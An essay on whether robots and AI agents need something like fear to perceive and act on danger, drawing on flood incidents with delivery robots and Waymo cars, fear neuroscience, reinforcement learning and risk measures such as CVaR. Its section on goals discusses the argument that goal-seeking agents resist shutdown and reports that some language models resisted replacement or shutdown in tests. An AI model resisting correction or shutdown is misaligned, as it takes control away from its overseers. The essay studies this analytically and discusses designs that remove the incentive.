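# Does an artificial agent need fear to perceive risk, and could it avoid fear's irrationality?

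## The question and what fear does

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Some of these agents now work where they can be harmed or cause harm, so they need some way to deal with danger. Animals, including humans, do this largely through fear. Philosophers of emotion, neuroscientists and engineers have all considered whether a machine needs anything similar, often with different concerns in mind.

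A delivery robot is carrying a parcel across a city in heavy rain. Its shortest route runs through an underpass with water in it. If the water is shallow, the robot can drive through and arrive on time, but deep water would ruin its motors and the parcel. A detour over higher ground is dry but would make the parcel late. The robot has to choose a route before it knows how deep the water is.

Machines already face this kind of choice. In February 2026, a sidewalk robot got into difficulty in a flooded street in West Hollywood. It eventually backed up and reached the sidewalk, according to a witness in the Los Angeles Times' *A delivery robot battles the elements in West Hollywood* (2026). The outcome was worse on 20 April, when an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on file with the US road-safety regulator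 NHTSA, states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on. The flood washed it into a creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

Seven months later, the opposite problem arose during a storm in San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A rider elsewhere in the city reported that his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half. These stops may have been overcautious, but their cause is unclear. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (Engadget, 2026) describes the cars only as seemingly unable or unwilling to drive through water, and a car that stops before a flood of unknown depth may be right to do so.

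A miss is a failure to respond to a danger that is present, and a false alarm is a response to one that is absent. The San Antonio car is an awkward example of a miss because it did register the water. It had risk perception, which here means registering that harm is possible, with some estimate of how likely and how bad it is, in a form that can guide action. It apparently also had a danger signal, an internal variable that rises with expected harm and changes what the agent does. The car slowed down, but not enough.

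This raises two separate questions. Does noticing and acting on danger require something that works like fear? If so, must it also produce fear's errors, meaning responses that serve the agent's aims worse than others it could have chosen on the same information? Answering yes to the first leaves the second open. One could hold that the robot needs an alarm but that engineers can tune it better than evolution tuned ours, or that any alarm that is fast enough and uses few enough resources to be useful will sometimes go off at puddles. Answering no to the first would not guarantee good judgment either, since a robot with nothing like fear can still misjudge the water.

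### The jobs of fear

There is no agreed definition of fear, but the most convenient one for comparing animals with machines comes from the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs. *The Biology of Fear* (Adolphs, 2013) treats fear as a central state of an organism. Threatening stimuli cause this state, which then causes patterns of behaviour that help the organism avoid or cope with the threat. Running away and the conscious experience of being afraid are both evidence for the state, but neither is the state itself.

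Such a state links stimulus and response more loosely than a reflex does. A frightened rat may freeze or bolt, depending on how close the threat is and whether it can escape, and the state can outlast whatever set it off. The threshold for switching from freezing to escape also varies. Adolphs cites measurements in which trapped wild rats switched when an experimenter was on average 2.5 metres away, while domestic rats and wild rats reared in a laboratory let the experimenter come within 1 to 1.5 metres.

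The state does several jobs at once. They are worth pulling apart, because a machine might need some of them and not others.

An animal first has to detect the threat, and hearing alone isn't enough. Mobbs (2019), in *Viewpoints*, put questions about fear to six researchers. One of them, Kay Tye, described a grazing deer that hears a twig snap. In open country, where a predator has nowhere to hide, the deer may keep grazing. If it sees a deer it knows, the sound may be a reason to approach. Next to dense brush, the sound may set off fear. The sound is the same each time, so the deer must be detecting something about the whole situation.

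Detecting a danger changes an animal's behavior only if the animal weighs the danger against its other aims. Rodents eat less in an unfamiliar place, for example, because possible danger counts for more against a meal there, even though the food is just as nourishing. Adolphs lists this reduced eating among the standard laboratory measures of anxiety.

Sometimes a frightened animal has to stop what it is doing altogether. Rats readily learn to press a lever for food, but Michael Fanselow, another of the researchers in *Viewpoints*, observes that this behaviour is virtually impossible to study in a frightened rat. He explains that an animal can survive missing one meal, so it can experiment with ways of getting food, but deliberating in front of a predator makes death more likely. Animals therefore evolved ready-made reactions to danger. Fanselow accepts that, as a result, a particular instance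 of fear behaviour may be irrational in the situation at hand.

Fear also prepares the body and the senses for what comes next, even before a person has decided what to do. Wide eyes and flared nostrils, for example, signal fear to other people, but according to Adolphs they also let a person detect things further out in the visual field and draw in more air through the nose, which helps with smelling.

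Finally, the animal learns from harm. *Basic emotions and adaptation* describes the usual experiment, in which a rat hears a tone and then receives a shock to its feet. After a few pairings, the tone alone produces the same response as the shock. According to Tye, a single trial can be enough, and these associations are among the most rapidly learned.

Fanselow points out that an animal can learn from harm without learning fear. If an experimenter pairs a new flavour with a toxin, a rat later consumes less of anything with that flavour, but it does not show the defensive behaviour it uses against a predator. So even in rats, avoiding what caused harm before is not enough to establish fear. A robot that has learned to keep out of underpasses might be more like the rat that avoids a flavour than the rat that freezes at a tone.

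Five separate devices could in principle do these jobs, which raises the question of whether the jobs belong together. *The neural circuits of innate fear*, a review of research on animals, reports three criteria for a brain structure that produces an emotion-like internal state. The structure should combine signals from different senses, be necessary and sufficient to drive a varied set of defensive responses, and have activity that is needed to form a memory of the experience. A structure that meets all three sits between perception and action and coordinates the two. The evidence for such a structure is thin, because the review found very few studies that have looked for one. Those studies suggest that a system in the hypothalamus may play this role for fear of predators.

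Fear's role can therefore be defined narrowly or broadly. In the narrow role, fear predicts a bad outcome and steers the animal away from it. In the broad role, it also makes lasting changes to attention, speed of decision, memory and readiness to act. The rat that avoids a flavour has something that fills the narrow role, but only the broad role covers everything that happens to the rat at the lever.

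### Perceiving risk, being in fear and feeling afraid

People often perceive risk without fear. An actuary, for example, can price a house's flood risk without feeling afraid. *Self-regulation of emotional responses to Zika* describes fear as one possible response to a perceived threat, such as when a driver sees an oncoming car drift into her lane. Once fear has started, the paper adds, it heightens vigilance and tends to make people overestimate the likelihood of bad outcomes. In humans, therefore, the estimate of danger is partly a cause of fear and partly a product of it. One question is whether a machine could have the first half of this loop without the second.

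An agent can also perceive a risk without knowing its size. Adolphs notes that economists use "risk" when the probability is known and "ambiguity" when the probability is itself uncertain. A robot that has never encountered this underpass in the rain faces ambiguity. Here, "risk perception" covers both cases. Animals tend to respond to both by cautiously sampling their surroundings for more information. The robot might do this by edging forward until the water reaches its wheels.

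Adolphs thinks that the state of fear causes the feeling of fear, among other effects, in some species and under some conditions. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist whose experiments did much to establish how rats learn about threats, disagrees. He defines fear as the conscious awareness of being in harm's way, and argues that the circuits that make a rat freeze should have another name, such as defensive survival circuits. His main evidence comes from people. *As soon as there was life, there was danger* describes experiments that presented threats too briefly for participants to notice. Their bodies responded, and so did the amygdala, a brain structure that plays a large part in processing threats, but the participants reported no fear. In later studies, healthy participants reported no emotional feeling even when experimenters pressed them.

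These findings show that defensive responses can occur without reported fear, but not that nothing was felt, since a faint feeling might go unreported. Adolphs considers unnoticed fear a more controversial idea than fear with an unnoticed cause. *Tonic immobility and phenomenal consciousness in animals*, a review of the paralysis that some animals show when a predator holds them, describes LeDoux and Fanselow as still disagreeing over the word "fear".

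If fear is a feeling, asking whether a robot needs it means asking whether the robot needs to be conscious. If fear is instead the state that links threats to defences, the question is about causes and effects, and is more tractable because an engineer can investigate it without a theory of consciousness. The phrase "something that works like fear" refers to this second sense. It leaves open whether anything that played the role would also feel like something.

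This idea rests on functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a mental state is defined by what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. For example, one type of smoke alarm shines a beam of light and responds when smoke scatters it, while another contains a speck of radioactive material and responds when smoke disturbs a small electric current. Both are smoke alarms because smoke sets them off and they make a noise. Adolphs applies the same thought to animals when he remarks that fear in an octopus will have very different neural details from fear in a human or a rat. Two states are functionally equivalent when they have the same causes and effects within their systems, whatever their material. How closely the causes and effects must match is disputed, and Adolphs himself ties the concept to evolutionary history in a way that a bare functionalist would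 not.

### Reward, value and the critic

Much of the technical work on machines and danger uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. A designer might give the delivery robot a positive reward when it hands over the parcel, a slightly negative one for each minute on the road, and a very negative one if its motor floods.

A robot that looked only at the next reward would do badly, so the agent works with value: the total future reward that it expects from a situation, with later rewards discounted. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the coming rewards and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the total is

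r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

and the value is the average of that total over the ways things might go. Discounting matters for danger. With γ at 0.9, a loss of 100 that arrives as the third reward counts as a loss of 81 now. With γ at 0.5 it counts as 25. An agent of the latter sort can head towards a harm that it predicts quite accurately, simply because the harm is a few steps off.

The agent does not know these values at the start, so a part of it called the critic learns to predict them. After each step, the critic adds the reward received to the discounted prediction for the new situation, then moves its prediction for the previous situation some way towards that sum. If the robot loses a motor in standing water several times, the critic first assigns a low value to being in the water, then to the sight of water ahead, and after more trials to the ramp that leads down to it. As with the rat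 and the tone, an earlier event has come to signal a later harm.

If a drop in the critic's prediction makes the robot turn round, the prediction is working as a danger signal. But calling it fear would be hasty, because fear concerns threats in particular, while value puts everything on one scale, so a long, dull detour and a risky tunnel can get the same low number. The basic scheme also doesn't point the cameras at the water or speed up the next decision, unless a designer adds these responses or training happens to produce them.

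### What "requires" can mean

The question of whether risk perception requires a fear-like state combines at least three different questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The strongest claim is that it is logically impossible for an agent to perceive danger and act on it without a fear-like state. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute this, even if nobody could build it. Suppose an agent had unlimited computing time and, at every moment, worked out every consequence of every action and picked the best. It would have no use for an alarm that interrupts its plans, because it would already be reconsidering all of them continually. A defender of the claim could answer that the calculation itself fills the narrow role of fear, since it predicts bad outcomes and steers away from them. The disagreement is then about what "fear-like" should include, which no experiment can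 settle.

Real robots have small processors and poor sensors, and they may have little time to act, for example when water is rising. Perhaps an agent with those limits can cope with danger in practice only if it has a state that works quickly, needs little computation and does what fear does. Fanselow's argument about predators has this form. To test it for machines, one would compare designs that have the same resources and differ in whether they contain such a state. One would also have to decide what counts as part of the agent. After the accident in San Antonio, Waymo's immediate remedy was to restrict when and where its cars operated, through weather controls and changes to their maps. Such restrictions can keep a car out of a flood even if the car itself responds to water no better than before, because people and systems outside the car do part of the work of avoiding the danger.

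The weakest claim is that training might give an agent a fear-like state even though a different design would manage without one. Evolution may have done something similar in animals. Adolphs recounts Darwin's suggestion that expressions of emotion could be vestiges of behaviour that was once useful. Adolphs thinks this is only partly true, but the possibility shows why the presence of a trait is poor evidence that it was needed. Likewise, if researchers find a state that behaves like fear in a trained robot, they have learned only that this training on these tasks produced it. To find out whether the robot can do without it, they would still need to remove it and test the robot again.

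## Why an agent with a goal has something to lose

In July 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on artificial neural networks, described how a machine might come to have fear. The makers of a battle robot would want to give it goals such as not getting wiped out, he said on the podcast One Decision (*The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, 2025). They would also want to give it something like the human amygdala, so that when it sees a big battle robot "it gets scared and runs away".

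When one of the hosts asked how anyone could give a robot an emotion, Hinton replied that an embarrassed person goes red in the face and avoids the same situation in future. A robot won't go red unless its makers wire it to, but Hinton thinks it could still be embarrassed, in the sense that the situation is unpleasant for it and it will avoid it in future.

In this example the makers take two separate decisions. They write survival into the robot's goals, and they build a part that produces fear. A more ambitious argument tries to derive both from the bare fact that the robot has a goal:

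1. The agent has a goal, and it can make progress towards that goal only while it works.
2. Destruction would therefore cost the agent progress.
3. An agent that chooses actions by their expected progress must count this cost whenever its actions affect the chance of destruction.
4. To count the cost, the agent needs a danger signal.
5. The danger signal has to work like fear.

In the best-known case for self-preservation, Omohundro (2008), an AI researcher, argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to turn it off unless its makers designed it very carefully. He gives the reason in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008. A robot that no longer works can't play chess, so if the robot scores outcomes by how much chess it plays, any action that lets someone turn it off gets a very low score. Instrumental self-preservation means that an agent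 avoids destruction because destruction would prevent its goal, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

Omohundro assumes that the robot consistently maximises utility, and supports this with a theorem from economics. An agent whose preferences don't fit a single scale of utility can waste resources. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, it will drive in circles. He expects powerful systems that can modify themselves to remove such inconsistencies. The argument also holds only if the agent can represent its own destruction and affect whether it happens. An ordinary chess program can do neither, since it represents only the board, and it does nothing to protect its power supply.

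### The price of destruction

How much an agent should give up to stay in one piece depends on what its future is worth. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it works, and its discount factor is 0.99. After the reward for the present step, its future is worth

0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 0.99 / (1 − 0.99) = 99.

The robot can now take a shortcut that pays a bonus of 3 but carries a 5% chance of destruction. The expected loss is 5% of 99, or 4.95, which is more than the bonus, so the robot takes the longer route.

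With a discount factor of 0.9, the same future is worth only 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The expected loss falls to 0.45, so the robot takes the shortcut. The choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.984, where the future is worth 60. Both robots assign the same probability to the danger and differ only in how much they value the future. Their choices would be the same if the shortcut were available at every step. The far-sighted robot would expect a total of about 67 from always taking it and 100 from never taking it, while the short-sighted one would expect about 28 from always taking it and 10 from never taking it.

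The reward includes no term for survival. Both robots are also risk-neutral, meaning they rank options only by average outcome, so the caution doesn't come from giving extra weight to bad outcomes.

The sums assume that the robot works normally until it suddenly doesn't. Often an agent runs down a resource instead, such as money or battery charge. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gave an agent a budget that every reward raises or lowers. If a loss would take the budget below zero, the budget stops at zero and the agent earns nothing more. Its only instruction is to collect as much reward as it can over a fixed number of rounds. They prove that the value of its position splits into two parts:

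value = expected reward now, with any loss capped at the budget + expected value of the later rounds the agent survives to play.

An agent with a budget of 10 loses 10 whether the bad outcome counts as −20 or −100, and this cap on its losses gives it a reason to gamble. But losing the whole budget stops the agent, so it also has a reason to be cautious if it could gain from later rounds.

One of the paper's examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. Asking vaguely for more detail always earns 1. A moderate answer earns 10 with a probability of 90% and otherwise loses 20, an average of 7. A very detailed answer earns 10 with a probability of 95% and otherwise loses 100, an average of 4.5. With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant can lose at most 10, so the averages become 1, 8 and 9, and it gives the very detailed answer. With little patience left but many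 rounds to go, it asks for more detail and slowly builds up the user's patience. Once the budget is large enough, it gives the moderate answer, which has the highest average when losses aren't capped.

The assistant has the same objective throughout, so having something to lose doesn't always make an agent careful. If a delivery robot's losses stop counting once it stops working, it might have little reason to avoid the underpass on its last job with a nearly flat battery, though its owner would still have to pay for the motors. A larger penalty for flooding wouldn't help, because the robot's loss is already at the cap. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer can instead reward an action that cannot lead to the bad outcome, but they can't guarantee a remedy where no such action exists.

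They also tested five language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, on a small game. The player starts with $1 and picks a coin each round. The silver coin always pays $1, while the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. A player who runs out of money must stop. Over three rounds, starting with gold leaves the player with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for silver, but over ten rounds silver is the better start.

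The three models built to reason at length chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one, as the theory predicts. When the researchers told them to answer quickly, all three chose silver in the short game too. The two models without extended reasoning also chose silver in the short game.

These were single illustrative runs on models from 2024 and 2025, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues don't present them as statistics. The choice of silver is also weak evidence of concern for survival, since silver has the higher average payoff in any single round if losses count in full. One of the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted the full $10 loss in the last round of the ten-round game, although it had capped the loss in the three-round game. It chose the right coin without weighing survival as the theory describes.

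### Goals that do not favour survival

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says that arguments and case studies strongly suggest self-preservation is likely to emerge "no matter the initial goal". This does not hold in every case. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AIs with the same goals, where the less capable one may do best to destroy itself and let the other pursue those goals. An agent might also have the goal of shutting down.

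*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) complicates the shutdown case. An agent whose goal is to shut down learns to value steps towards that goal because they are useful. If it confuses their value with reward, it may stay on indefinitely to collect more. That behaviour comes from the agent's error and doesn't follow from its goal.

Ordinary rewards can also produce exceptions. If a delivery robot loses 1 for every minute on the road and a closed bridge has made its delivery impossible, its future is worth −99 at a discount factor of 0.99. Destruction would end these losses, so a 5% chance of it is worth 4.95 to the robot. Unless the designer has also penalised flooding, this robot will take the shortcut that the earlier robot avoided, based on the same calculation.

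*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises the subtler objection that survival may serve one of an agent's goals but not its goals as a whole. For example, if a robot's goals are to deliver parcels and to obey its owner, staying switched on helps it deliver parcels, but resisting the off switch means disobeying its owner. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued from decision theory that randomly selected desires produce only a bias towards choices like staying switched on.

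*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the loss doesn't depend on any such bias. If a goal requires the agent to operate for some period, the agent achieves less of that goal when it is shut down early, whatever the goal is. This gives the agent an incentive to avoid shutdown, but the paper concedes that the incentive isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also notes that an agent could value keeping its options open without valuing this enough to cause a catastrophe. The short-sighted robot shows that an agent can act against such an incentive, since it took the shortcut even though avoiding destruction was worth 0.45 to it.

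Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* also objects that the argument treats AI too much like an evolved organism, when designers can make an AI's goals conditional and keep them under outside control. The objection about evolution fails because Omohundro's reasoning uses only the agent's goal and how being switched off would affect it. The point about design is fair. A robot whose goal is to deliver parcels until someone tells it to stop has no reason to resist that instruction, though it still has a reason to avoid the flood. Omohundro himself allows for such design, describing self-protection as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

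Some language models have resisted replacement or shutdown in adversarial tests. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) attributes this resistance to the pursuit of assigned goals, not to a survival instinct.

An agent with a goal has a stronger reason to perceive risk than to preserve itself, because its own destruction is only one of the things that can go wrong. A bomb-disposal robot whose owners regard it as expendable may have no reason to protect itself, but it still has to notice a bystander walking towards the bomb.

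### Vulnerability by design

Omohundro derives a reason to survive from an agent's other goals, whereas the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio start with survival. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019), they object that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own. Living things have something like this through homeostasis, which keeps the body's internal states within a range compatible with life. On their view, feelings are the mental expression of how that regulation is going.

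They start building such a machine by making it easier to damage, rather than by adding armour or processing power. Nerdist quotes them calling this "introducing vulnerability". Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes a robot with a soft body and embedded sensors, so that a cut in its skin threatens the parts underneath and the robot can detect it. A neural network, which learns by adjusting the strengths of its internal connections, relates what the robot sees and hears to what is happening inside it. The robot then acts to bring its internal state back into the viable range, for instance by starting a repair. A metal robot whose technicians keep it charged and at the right temperature has little need for these abilities.

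Man and Damasio hope that such a robot would discover its own ways of protecting itself, and eventually its own values, without a programmer having to foresee every danger. They also think it might benefit from acting as if it had feelings, even if it never had any inner experience.

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) later tested a much simpler kind of vulnerability. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and let the digits affect its learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each error. The digits 0 to 4 lowered the rate and 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, for example every 100 images, the network could accept or refuse the current digit's effect. It simulated itself on recent images with both the new rate and the old, and accepted the change if the new rate improved its accuracy. The researchers then made the world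 unreliable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits.

When the labels stayed fixed, a network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate, slightly ahead of the self-regulating network. With 500 label swaps in each pass through the data, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving.

It is doubtful whether vulnerability produced the improvement. Of the other two networks in the comparison, one had a constant learning rate and the other had a rate that varied at random. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test standard methods for adjusting the rate, so perhaps any sensible adjustment would have helped. The network also seems to be little affected by its own mistakes. In the paper's pseudocode, an accepted digit has the effect of whatever digit the network took it for, so a 9 mistaken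 for a 0 has the same effect as a real 0.

When the researchers alternated periods of frequent swaps with calm ones, the network raised its learning rate during the frequent swaps and was slow to lower it afterwards. They suggest that this may explain its relatively poor accuracy in later calm periods. The raised learning rate played a role a little like fear's broad one, because it changed how the network learned and lasted after the frequent swaps had ended.

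### From a costly loss to a fear-like state

Even if an agent has something to lose by being destroyed, it may not need a danger signal. Its makers can keep it out of danger, as Waymo tried to do with weather controls and map changes, or give it a fixed rule never to enter an underpass. The agent needs its own signal when its makers can't tell safe situations from dangerous ones in advance and only the agent is there to do so. The delivery robot in the rain is in that position, at least if its makers want it to use the underpass when the water is shallow.

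A danger signal can be a single number. In the shortcut calculation, the figure of 4.95 changed the robot's route, and it would have been higher if destruction had been more likely or caused a greater loss. That is enough for fear's narrow role of predicting and avoiding harm. If "fear-like" means no more than this, the argument succeeds, but any program that subtracts expected losses from expected gains is then fear-like too. Hinton seems to mean something more, since he talks of something like an amygdala.

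The argument's five steps don't establish the broad role unless we also assume that the agent can't deal with danger well enough by including expected harm in its ordinary comparison of options, and so needs a state that also changes what it attends to, how fast it decides and what it remembers. This doesn't follow from the agent having a goal, or from what it would lose by being destroyed. The agents in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' model have a great deal to lose, and they behave cautiously when caution benefits them. They do this without any alarm interrupting them, by working backwards from the final round and calculating the best action for every possible budget.

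Unlike a robot in traffic, those agents know every probability, have only one resource to watch, and can finish the calculation before they act. The missing premise is therefore a claim about limited time, computation and knowledge, and it may well be true of many real machines.

Hinton's example makes the premise easy to overlook because a battle robot facing a bigger one plainly has no time to think. A chess robot whose owner plans to unplug it next week has plenty of time. And if the battle robot needs only speed, a simple reflex might be enough. An automatic emergency brake can react quickly to an obstacle without changing how the car interprets the next shadow on the road.

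## Estimating danger and weighing the worst outcomes

An agent with time to think may be able to handle danger by calculation alone. The delivery robot outside the flooded underpass would need to predict what could happen on each route, assign a probability and a value to every outcome, combine these into one number per route, and take the route with the higher number.

Suppose the underpass pays 10 if the water is shallow and loses 500 if it is deep, and the probability of deep water is 0.01. The detour pays 4 for certain. The usual way to combine the figures is the expected value, or average outcome:

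expected value = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃ + …

Each x is an outcome and each p is its probability. For the underpass, this gives 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9. The detour is worth 4, so a risk-neutral robot drives through the water.

This calculation is enough for risk perception, and the robot didn't need to narrow its attention or interrupt a plan to do it. On this view, fear is an animal's rough, fast way of doing the same calculation, and a machine that can do it properly doesn't need fear.

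### Where the 1% comes from

A small change in the inputs can change the decision, so it matters how the robot estimated the probability of deep water. If that probability were 1.2% instead of 1%, the underpass would be worth 3.88 and the robot should take the detour.

Perhaps its owner has logged thousands of trips in similar rain, and one in a hundred ran into deep water. The robot then has a good model of the world and is uncertain only about the outcome. Or perhaps it has never seen this underpass, and its software estimated the 1% from a handful of other streets. In that case the model itself may be wrong. Engineers call uncertainty about the outcome aleatoric and uncertainty about the model epistemic. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), a proposal for building machines that plan, lists seven sources of uncertainty under these two headings, ranging from a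 random or chaotic world to a model trained on too little data.

An average can hide the difference between an uncertain probability and a well-established one. Suppose the robot finds two models equally credible, one putting the chance of deep water at 0.5% and the other at 1.5%. The underpass is worth 7.45 under the first model and 2.35 under the second. Averaging them gives 4.9, the same as for a well-established 1%. The difference appears over many trips, because luck tends to even out but a robot with the wrong model makes the same mistake every time it rains.

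*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) describes a more cautious approach, in which the agent calculates the average under every set of probabilities it can't rule out and bases its decision on the lowest. The lowest average here is 2.35, so the robot takes the detour. Majumdar and Pavone note that people also tend to avoid gambles whose odds they don't know.

### From the average to the worst 5%

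Even when the probabilities are right, the average outcome may be a poor guide. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger in a self-driving car would be happy to hear that, on average, it doesn't crash. Judging by the worst possible outcome is no better, since a car whose goal is never to crash would never drive.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between these extremes. It is the average outcome within the worst stated fraction of cases. Let α be that fraction, and line up all the cases from worst to best, so that q(t) is the outcome a fraction t of the way along. Then

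CVaR at α = (1/α) × ∫₀^α q(t) dt.

At 5%, the worst cases for the underpass consist of the 1% with deep water and another 4% in which the robot gets through as normal:

(0.01 × (−500) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −92.

The detour pays 4 in every case, so its CVaR is 4, and the robot takes it.

The designer chooses the 5%. At 100%, CVaR is the average, 4.9, and at 1% it is the flood alone, −500. The two routes tie at 85%, so in this example giving even slightly more weight to the worst cases changes the decision. A related measure, value at risk, is only the outcome at the 5% mark. For the underpass that outcome is 10, which doesn't reflect the flood at all. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced value at risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

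CVaR, in turn, ignores everything outside the worst cases, so once the robot is safely past the water and nothing can go badly wrong, CVaR gives it no reason to hurry. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), the agent therefore finds the plans with the best CVaR and then chooses the one with the best average among them. In the paper's experiments, this significantly improved average cost in every test environment without worsening CVaR. Designers can also mix the two measures, as in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025). If the robot gives CVaR a weight of 1% and the average a weight of 99%, the underpass is worth 3.93, already less than the detour.

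### A safety margin or a preference

A robot might give extra weight to bad outcomes because its model could be wrong. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves that CVaR equals the ordinary average under the worst modelling errors within a set limit. For a CVaR of 5%, the true probability of any sequence of events can be up to 20 times the estimate. If deep water has a probability of 20% instead of 1%, the average for the underpass is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 500 = −92, as before. The limit applies to the whole journey, so the robot doesn't have to assume that the worst happens at every junction.

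On this reading, the extra weight is a safety margin for errors in the estimate, and it should shrink as evidence comes in. If depth gauge readings from thousands of storms confirm that the figure is 1%, a robot that added the weight only for this reason should start using the underpass.

A robot that still took the detour would show a preference about risk, and philosophers disagree over whether such a preference is rational. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, an agent should rank options by their average utility, where utility measures how much the agent values each outcome. The theory can accommodate caution only by changing the values. Counting the flood as −600, for instance, would reduce the underpass to 3.9, and the robot would take the detour. But perhaps the flood really is only as bad as −500, and the owner would still rather not gamble.

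In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak defends this sort of caution with an example of two people who would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would get as much from the second $50 as from the first, but he would rather not risk ending up with nothing. Under expected utility theory, Bob's choice can be explained only as if he, like Alice, valued the second $50 less. Buchak argues that Bob is not making a mistake, because his beliefs and desires don't determine how much weight he should give a guaranteed minimum against the chance of something better, and he has to decide that for himself.

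She represents his answer with a risk function, r. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one,

risk-weighted value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome).

This formula gives the ordinary average if r(p) = p. If r(p) = p², the coin toss is worth $25 to Bob and the underpass is worth −500 + 0.9801 × 510, or about −0.15, so he would take the detour. CVaR at 5% fits the same formula, with a risk function that stays at 0 until p reaches 0.95 and then rises in a straight line to 1. So if Buchak's defence succeeds, it also covers the robot that uses CVaR.

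The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) raises the worry that an agent like Bob has preferences that don't match its own estimates of what the options are worth. Buchak would presumably reply that the average is not the only sensible way to measure a gamble's worth.

A more formal objection comes from the sure-thing principle. According to this principle, if two plans have the same results whenever a certain event happens, an agent should rank them as it would if it learned that the event hadn't happened. In *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book, Briggs (2015) identifies the principle as a root of the dispute.

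The CVaR robot can violate this. Suppose that each morning there is a 2% chance that the day's job will take it past the underpass, and that every other job pays 50. At the 5% level, the plan "use the underpass if sent there" has a CVaR of 31.96 and "use the detour if sent there" has a CVaR of 31.6, so the robot plans to use the underpass. But if it is sent there and applies the same rule on arrival, the underpass scores −92 and it takes the detour. Its choice changes because in the morning the whole 2% fits inside the worst 5% of cases, so CVaR weighs the underpass's outcomes as an ordinary average would. On arrival, the flood makes up a fifth of the worst 5% of cases.

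A bookmaker could make money from an agent that changes its mind so predictably. Briggs reports Buchak's answer that the agent can either stick to its original plan or take its later choices into account when it plans. Chow and colleagues' method keeps the robot to its original plan by updating its risk level as it goes. By the time the robot reaches the underpass, that level has risen from 5% to 100%, so it judges by the average outcome and drives through as planned. An agent that instead plans around its later choices will sometimes accept a loss to avoid information, which is a drawback in a system meant to notice danger.

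*Rational risk‐aversion* (2024) accepts that expected utility theory is too restrictive but finds a different fault in Buchak's alternative. It holds that an agent indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to letting a coin decide between them. The CVaR robot violates this principle because it values the underpass at −92, the same as a certain loss of 92, but values a coin toss between the two at about −133. In the coin toss, losses of 92 replace the safe crossings in the worst 5% of outcomes.

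These objections show that a preference against risk makes the robot's choices less consistent, but not that the robot has miscalculated. A designer who understands this may reasonably accept the inconsistency.

The CVaR robot also behaves somewhat like a frightened person. Frightened people tend to overestimate the likelihood of bad outcomes, and the robot acts as if the flood were 20 times likelier than it estimates. But its estimate stays at 1%, and it can report that figure to its owner. Its designer sets the limit of 20 in advance, and a sudden bang doesn't raise it. The robot's estimate of danger makes it cautious, but its caution doesn't change the estimate the way a frightened person's does.

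### LeCun's critic

LeCun proposes an agent that plans by calculation. A perception module estimates the state of the world, and an actor proposes a sequence of actions. A world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores them. The actor revises the sequence to improve the score, carries out the first action or two, and starts again.

The score is a single number that LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's discomfort, so the agent tries to keep it low. For a state s, it has two parts:

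C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, which measures how bad things are now and is hard-wired by the designers. In a robot, it might respond to excessive force, dangerous heat or a nearly flat battery. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds violations of fixed rules about behaviour. LeCun insists that learning must not alter the intrinsic cost, or the agent could drift towards bad behaviour.

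The trainable critic (TC) predicts future intrinsic cost. It learns from remembered states and the costs that followed them. In the simplest version, training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual costs.

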